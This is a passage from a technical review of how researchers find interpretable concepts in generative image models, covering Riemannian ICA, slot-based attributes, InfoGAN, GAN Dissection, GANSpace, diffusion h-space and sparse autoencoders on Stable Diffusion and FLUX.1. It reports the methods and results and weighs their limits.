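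Researchers can measure how orthogonal a trained flow is, but they can't tell from this whether the process that produced the photographs was orthogonal. Galperin and Köthe suspect that orthogonal flows can't fit every distribution, so they use a penalty to encourage orthogonality without requiring it. The method doesn't yet disentangle data made up of separate groups, such as different digits or kinds of object. Faces are easier because they form a single group.

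### Riemannian ICA

The methods so far look for one set of factors that applies to a whole dataset. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) presents a method, RICA, that looks for factors around one data point at a time. RICA needs the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances between nearby points. The metric could come from an existing image encoder, so that two images are close when their codes are close.

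RICA starts from one point and considers the straightest paths leading away from it. It then chooses directions that don't interact in the log-density at that point, up to second order. To find them, it diagonalises what Cunningham calls the disentanglement tensor:

D = ∇² ln ρ − ⅓ Ric.

The first term contains the second derivatives of the log-density, measured relative to the metric. The second corrects for curvature and is zero when the space is flat. For two independent Gaussian factors in flat space with variances of 4 and 1, D has the values −0.25 and −1 along the two axes. Because the values differ, the axes are determined up to order and sign. With equal variances, D has the same value in every direction, so any rotation of the axes fits equally well.

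Cunningham tested RICA on artificial data with 32 or 36 sources from four kinds of geometric space, including a sphere and a torus, each with two coordinate systems. RICA's average correlation with the true sources was 1.00 in all eight settings. The average correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 for linear ICA and from 0.35 to 0.90 for a nonlinear version.

RICA had a large advantage in this comparison because it was given the exact metric and density that produced the data. It also failed when points lay so far from the starting point that paths could no longer be traced back uniquely. The test confirms the mathematics but does not show that the method can find factors in photographs. The calculation currently takes too much computation for typical image encoders, and it requires a density that is usually unknown. Even if both problems were solved, RICA would provide local directions for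 each photograph but would not show that a direction in one photograph means the same thing in another.

### Attributes in scenes with several objects

A single list of factors is awkward for a scene with a red cube and a blue cylinder, because "colour" has two values. Slot Attention avoids this by giving each object a separate code, called a slot. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) divides each slot into blocks for attributes such as colour and shape.

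One identifiability guarantee requires each slot to be a sum of contributions, or blocks, from its attributes, and each attribute's values to form clusters, such as red, green and blue. Under further conditions, the blocks are identifiable up to their order and a constant shift. One condition concerns the number of clusters, because two attributes with two and three values could otherwise be mistaken for a single attribute with six. The guarantee treats the slots as fixed, so it doesn't cover finding the objects in the first place.

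If the assumption about sums holds, changing an object from red to blue should shift its slot in the same direction whatever the object. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with pairs of scenes that differed in one attribute of one object. On simple rendered scenes, two estimates of the same change had a cosine similarity of 0.75 in one model, compared with 0.16 for different changes. On the more complex MOVi-C scenes, another model's values were only 0.22 and 0.10, which the researchers attribute to errors in separating the objects. Repeating the test on photographs would require pairs that differ in a single known attribute.

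LinSlot could also swap attributes between objects in rendered scenes, such as giving one object another's colour. It doesn't explicitly represent lighting, style or background, so it leaves out several factors that β-VAEs had found in faces.

### From a recovered factor to a concept

Even a perfectly recovered factor has no name and no natural boundaries. A unit might track the curve of a mouth, but the mathematics doesn't determine where a smile begins. Because the guarantees allow each factor to be rescaled, equal changes in a unit's value needn't look equal to a person.

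The mathematical conditions can also select features that few people would treat as concepts, such as the wave-like background patterns among EOFlow's stable features. They can also fail to separate concepts that people name separately. Smiling and squinting both narrow the eyes, so their effects on the pixels overlap, and a strictly orthogonal code could not give each its own unit.

Researchers therefore have to test with people whether a factor is a human concept, for example by asking them to name it or use it as a control. The 2026 experiments on orthogonality, entropy-ordered flows and RICA instead measured recovery, stability or agreement with existing labels. Galperin and Köthe call their interpretations of the CelebA features tentative.

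## Concepts in GANs and diffusion models, 2016–2026

A high β reduces detail, so β-VAEs often produce blurred images. GANs and diffusion models produce much sharper ones. Most of them have no training objective that favours separate factors, so researchers have usually looked for recognisable concepts inside a trained network. InfoGAN, which appeared in the same month as the first β-VAE paper, does have such an objective.

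### Making some inputs recoverable

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Nothing in this contest gives any single random number a meaning. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, therefore split the generator's input into ordinary noise and a small code c. They rewarded the generator whenever another network, Q, could recover c from the finished image x. The reward is a weight λ times

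E[ln Q(c | x)] + H(c),

where H(c) is the entropy of the code. This quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

For MNIST's handwritten digits, the code had one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables. In a test with the ten-valued variable alone, the bound quickly reached its maximum, the variable's entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so Q could recover the value almost every time. Each value mostly produced one digit, and matching values to digits let the variable classify MNIST images with a 5% error rate. The continuous variables controlled the digit's slant and width. On CelebA, the code included ten variables with ten values each, and some of these variables changed head rotation, glasses, hair style and emotion.

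The reward does not solve the problem of rotation, because a reversible mixture of two variables carries the same information as the variables themselves. A generator that responds to the mixture can therefore earn the same reward. Human knowledge also helped InfoGAN, since the choice of exactly ten values for digits drew on prior knowledge of the data. On rendered faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues used different training settings for different factors and showed the run, out of five, that most resembled earlier supervised results. On dSprites, InfoGAN later scored well below β-VAE.

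### Switching off parts of a GAN

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined GANs whose training did not reward making the input recoverable from the image. Each was a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. Its layers consist of channels, each a small map with one number per location. Bau and colleagues call a channel a unit, but it lies inside the generator and is not a latent unit.

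They located the channels for an object in three steps:

1. A segmentation network, trained separately with human labels, marks the objects in a large number of generated images.
2. A program enlarges a channel's map to the size of the image and keeps the area where its values exceed a threshold.
3. The program divides the overlap between this area and the object by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1.

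One channel in the living-room generator matched sofas with a score of 0.29, and one in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Almost no channels in the first layer matched objects. Many in layers 4 to 7 did, while those from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

A match does not show that a channel helps to draw the object. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for the 20 of 512 channels with the greatest effect on each object and set them to zero. In conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs shrank or thinned out and rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs had been. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects found in nearly every training image become close to mandatory in the generator's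 output.

The researchers also forced the 20 channels for doors to a high value at chosen places in church scenes. Doors appeared on buildings, with a size, orientation and style that suited the wall. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The channels therefore help produce a door but are not enough on their own, and the researchers could not explain how later layers suppress it.

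Some channels caused visible flaws. People picked out 20 of these by looking at images, and switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.2 to 27.1. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.2.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image patches that most strongly activated each of 512 channels in a living-room generator. For 201 channels, or 39%, at least half the answers used the same word. The automatic method chose that word for 104 of those 201. The method could find only concepts on the segmentation network's list, so it had no label for a channel that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture.

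### Directions that people name afterwards

A concept can also correspond to a direction that combines many numbers. StyleGAN, a generator known for realistic faces, converts its random input into a vector w of 512 numbers, which controls every layer. *GANSpace* (Härkönen et al., 2020) applies PCA to the w vectors of many random inputs. A user moves an image along one principal component with a slider, watches what changes and names the change.

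PCA works better on the latent vector w than on pixels because the generator handles the nonlinear mapping from w to an image, so PCA only has to find axes for w. Härkönen and colleagues compared these axes with random ones in a generator of cat images. When they fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

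Even the leading components mixed concepts. In the face generator, the second component changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it only to the first three layers left a fairly pure rotation, but a person had to find those layers. Other concepts stayed mixed even when edits were limited to certain layers. Making a car look sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. The direction for wrinkles aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that such links come from the training photographs, for example from the way advertisers photograph sports cars.

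*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes these directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled. Its own experiments use SliderSpace, which automatically finds and names axes in a diffusion model.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise n:

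xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) n.

The network receives the noisy image xₜ and learns to predict the noise n. The image is almost clean when αₜ is near 1 and almost all noise when αₜ is near 0. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it at each of many steps.

A diffusion model's starting noise has as many numbers as the image, so it is not a compressed code like a VAE's. But the denoising network is often a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small bottleneck layer and then enlarges it again. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) edited images by shifting the activations in this layer, which they call h-space. They tested the method on models that generate faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and art portraits.

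Kwon and colleagues found that a given shift had a similar effect on different images and at different steps. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, and the effects of different shifts roughly added together. One shift could add a smile to many faces, and a larger shift made the smile stronger. The researchers found each shift using text prompts and CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to match images with text. The search therefore started from human descriptions, even though the diffusion models themselves had not been trained on captions.

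In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) found such directions without using text. They generated random faces with a model trained on CelebA, recorded the bottleneck activations at every step and applied PCA to them. Several components had clear meanings, including pose, smile, gender and age. Moving the same distance in a random direction barely changed the image, and moving farther ruined it.

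Most of these components affected the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions that most altered the network's prediction for a single image. These directions are orthogonal, and so are their effects on the prediction. Separate noise encourages the same property in a VAE's decoder. Some of the directions closed the eyes, opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows, and the directions had similar effects on other faces.

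A U-Net's bottleneck holds only part of the information about an image, because skip connections carry some of it around the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, features such as gender were swapped too, but the backgrounds stayed. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) treats this as a difference from earlier generators, in which all the information passed through the bottleneck.

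The activations also change during denoising. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports fewer but stronger directions in early steps than in later ones. *SCALEX* (2025) describes raw h-space activations as noisy and highly dependent on the step. Some properties are more stable. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the activations for different artists' styles formed separate clusters at every noise level compared.

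### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA finds at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. If a network stores more features than that, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, PCA cannot give each feature its own axis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, because its code is much larger than its input. It works as follows:

1. The generator runs, and a program records the activations h at one location in the image. In one recent study, h has 512 numbers.
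2. An encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The resulting code z has far more entries than h, such as 65,536.
3. A decoder rebuilds h by adding up dictionary vectors f, each weighted by its entry: ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where b is a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on each active entry, proportional to its strength. With λ = 0.1, an entry with a strength of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

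Researchers interpret a dictionary entry by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. They test the interpretation by adding the entry's vector to the generator's activations and seeing how the image changes.

The SAE's penalty on active entries resembles the β-VAE's KL term, but the resulting codes are used differently. A β-VAE has at most a few dozen latent units, and each active unit describes every image, which suits properties that all images have, such as position or lighting. In an SAE, nearly all entries are zero for any one input, so an entry can represent something most images lack, such as a hat. A β-VAE also generates images from its code, while an SAE only encodes the activations of one layer of another network.

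An SAE's sparsity penalty also favours some axes over others because, as in SlowVAE, rotating a sparse code raises the sum of its absolute values. The favoured axes may not match human concepts.

### Following concepts from noise to image

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used SAEs to study when concepts appear during generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model trained on captioned images. They collected activations for 200,000 prompts and trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of the 50-step generation process.

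To name the entries, they generated images for another 40,000 prompts and had other networks detect and outline the objects. They named an entry after an object if the entry's active area and the object's outline had an overlap score above 0.5. They then used the named entries to predict where each object in 5,000 new prompts would appear.

At the first step, the predicted areas already had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished image, even though the model's own estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process. The prompt already contained the objects' names, so only their locations had to emerge from the noise.

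The group also tested whether the entries affected the image. They tried to make a bee, a book or a dog appear in only one quarter of the image, and to give the whole image a cartoon, beach or painting style.

| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Imposing a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves there | The layout changes, but the style does not appear |
| Middle | The layout stays, with some distortion | The style appears and the layout stays |
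| Final | Only small details change | Only fine texture changes |

The effect of changing a concept depends on the stage during generation at which the change is made. In one middle-stage test, a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image turned into a book, while the large book already in the scene stayed where it was. Early interventions had to be strong, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute partly to skip connections that let information bypass the edited layer.

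### Dictionary learning at a larger scale

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied SAEs to FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer with 12 billion parameters. FLUX.1 lacks a U-Net's bottleneck, so they took activations from layers spread through the network. They mostly used a version that can produce an image in one step.

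At first, over 99% of the dictionary entries were dead, meaning they were almost never active. A few directions held most of the variance in the activations, and the SAE used its capacity on those. Rescaling the data to give every principal component the same variance reduced the share of dead entries to below 30%.

The group then evaluated a dictionary of 64,000 entries, with at most 64 active at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that can read images, described what the images that most strongly activated an entry had in common, then checked single images against that description. SAE entries generally scored higher than the studied model's own neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally well.

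Shabalin and colleagues also tested ITDA, a method that fills its dictionary with recorded activations instead of learning new vectors. It scored about as well as the SAE on the automatic measure, which is based on how consistently an entry can be described, regardless of what kind of thing the description names. When the researchers examined the entries, they found that ITDA's mostly covered colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's included objects such as hats and faces.

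Adding an entry's vector to the activations often had the expected effect, but only with a suitable prompt. For example, an entry for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person".

### Concepts that generators leave out or overuse

A dictionary can also show how a generator's output differs from real photographs. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave the captions of 10,000 pictures to four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky). They trained their SAE on features from DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels, rather than on the generators, and obtained 32,000 concepts that they could look for in both real and generated pictures.

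For each concept, they subtracted its average activation in the real images from that in the generated ones and converted the difference d into a score:

δ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires its average to be at least 2.2 lower in the generated images, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

All four generators had a longer tail of suppressed concepts than of exaggerated ones. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wood textures in the background and dark shadows under animals. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, but version 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky.

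A low score does not always mean that a generator is unable to draw something, because the models received only the caption, which may not mention the bird feeder in the photograph. White documents are stronger evidence of inability, since all four models failed on an example whose caption asked for solid white. A close match can also mislead, because Bohacek and colleagues found generators reproducing apparently memorised layouts among the pairs of images with the smallest differences.

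### Using labels to align entries with concepts

Finding an entry for a particular concept is difficult when training uses no labels. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so several entries may respond to it. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added a supervised step. Its diffusion models were trained on faces, dogs or churches, without captions.

They first trained an ordinary SAE with 512 × 128 = 65,536 entries on the bottleneck activations. For each concept, they then used 1,000 real images and a pair of text descriptions to learn a linear map from the SAE's code to a shift in the activations. They used CLIP to check whether the shifted activations changed the picture as the text described. The entries with the largest weights in the map became the concept's entries.

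He et al. tested the result on faces. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each attribute from either one entry or 16, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing. They also edited 32 faces per attribute by changing only the top entry, then calculated an editing precision ratio, which is the average change in the intended attribute divided by the average change in other attributes.

| Attribute | Accuracy, one entry (%) | Accuracy, 16 entries (%) | Precision ratio, CASL | Precision ratio, best other method |
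|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1 | 99.3 | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 67.5 | 81.8 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 65.5 | 85.5 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 75.7 | 92.9 | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 67.7 | 93.8 | 1.39 | 1.30 |

CASL had the highest ratio for every attribute, but only its lead for smiling is large. Its other leads are between 0.03 and 0.13 and may be due to chance, because its ratios had standard deviations of at least 0.6 across the 32 faces. He and colleagues write that accuracy with 16 entries is above 93% for all the attributes, but the accuracies they report for big noses and youth do not exceed 93%.

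The accuracies also show that the concepts remained spread across several entries, since the best single entry for detecting a smile was right only two thirds of the time. But editing several entries at once made the changes less precise, so the entries that help to recognise a smile also affect other things.

### What the generators learned from

The original β-VAE results were striking because the network was trained without words. Several later generators were trained with them, and other studies used words or labels to guide the search for concepts.

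| Study | Generator learned from | Words or labels in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (InfoGAN) | Images | None |
| Bau and colleagues | Images of one kind of scene | Object labels, through a segmentation network |
| Härkönen and colleagues | Images; for one model, class labels too | None until people named the directions |
| Kwon and colleagues | Images | Text prompts, through CLIP |
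| Haas and colleagues (PCA) | Images | None until people named the directions |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Images with captions | Object labels, to name the entries |
| Shabalin and colleagues | Images with captions | A language model, to describe the entries |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Images with captions | None for the dictionary, which came from DINOv2 |
| He and colleagues | Images | Text descriptions, through CLIP |

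An entry for "cartoon" in Stable Diffusion cannot show that pictures alone are enough to learn the concept, because the model was trained to respond to millions of captions that had already sorted pictures by the words people use. The face directions that Haas and colleagues found with PCA and the sofa channels in the living-room GAN are better evidence, though people had still chosen the photographs, cropped the faces or grouped the scenes by type.

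### Random networks, dictionary size and seeds

A finding from language models raises doubts about SAEs in general. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and obtained features that scored about as well on automatic interpretability as those from trained models, possibly because random layers preserve some of the structure already in the input. An untrained image network would likewise respond differently to blue and green patches, and an SAE could turn that difference into a "blue" feature. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect simple properties such as colour. They compared their SAE features with the trained model's neurons, but a comparison with a randomly initialised copy of FLUX.1 would have tested this objection more directly.

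Interventions are the best evidence that the entries reflect something the generator learned. A network with random weights cannot draw a dog, so changing a few entries can move a dog only if the generator has been trained. This evidence covers only the entries that someone has tested. There are thousands of entries, and Tinaz and colleagues report interventions on three objects and three styles.

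In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If so, the number of concepts an SAE finds depends partly on the dictionary size its designer chooses. Measurements by He and colleagues are consistent with this. As they enlarged the dictionary from 8,192 to 262,144 entries, the reconstruction error kept falling, from 0.093 to 0.006, and the number of entries with an average activation above a fixed threshold rose from about 520 to about 1,020. Neither figure levelled off at a size that could count as the true number of concepts.

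The random seed affects SAEs too, as it does VAEs. Bohacek and colleagues say that ordinary SAEs often learn arbitrarily oriented dictionaries, which makes later analysis highly sensitive to the seed. They used an archetypal SAE, in which every dictionary vector must be a weighted average of real data points. This rules out directions far from any data and is meant to make the dictionary reproducible. A reproducible dictionary can still divide images differently from the way people do. On CelebA, for example, PCA gave the most stable features but did not match the labelled attributes best.

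Fixing the concepts in advance avoids most of these problems. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, gave each concept on a list its own block of ten entries and learned only the values in the blocks and the decoder. They used about 1,500 prompts and worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings, which encode the text, not the picture. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in every image they inspected, more than 50 in all, including combinations absent from training. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed as well. The method also cannot discover concepts missing from the list, which someone has to write.
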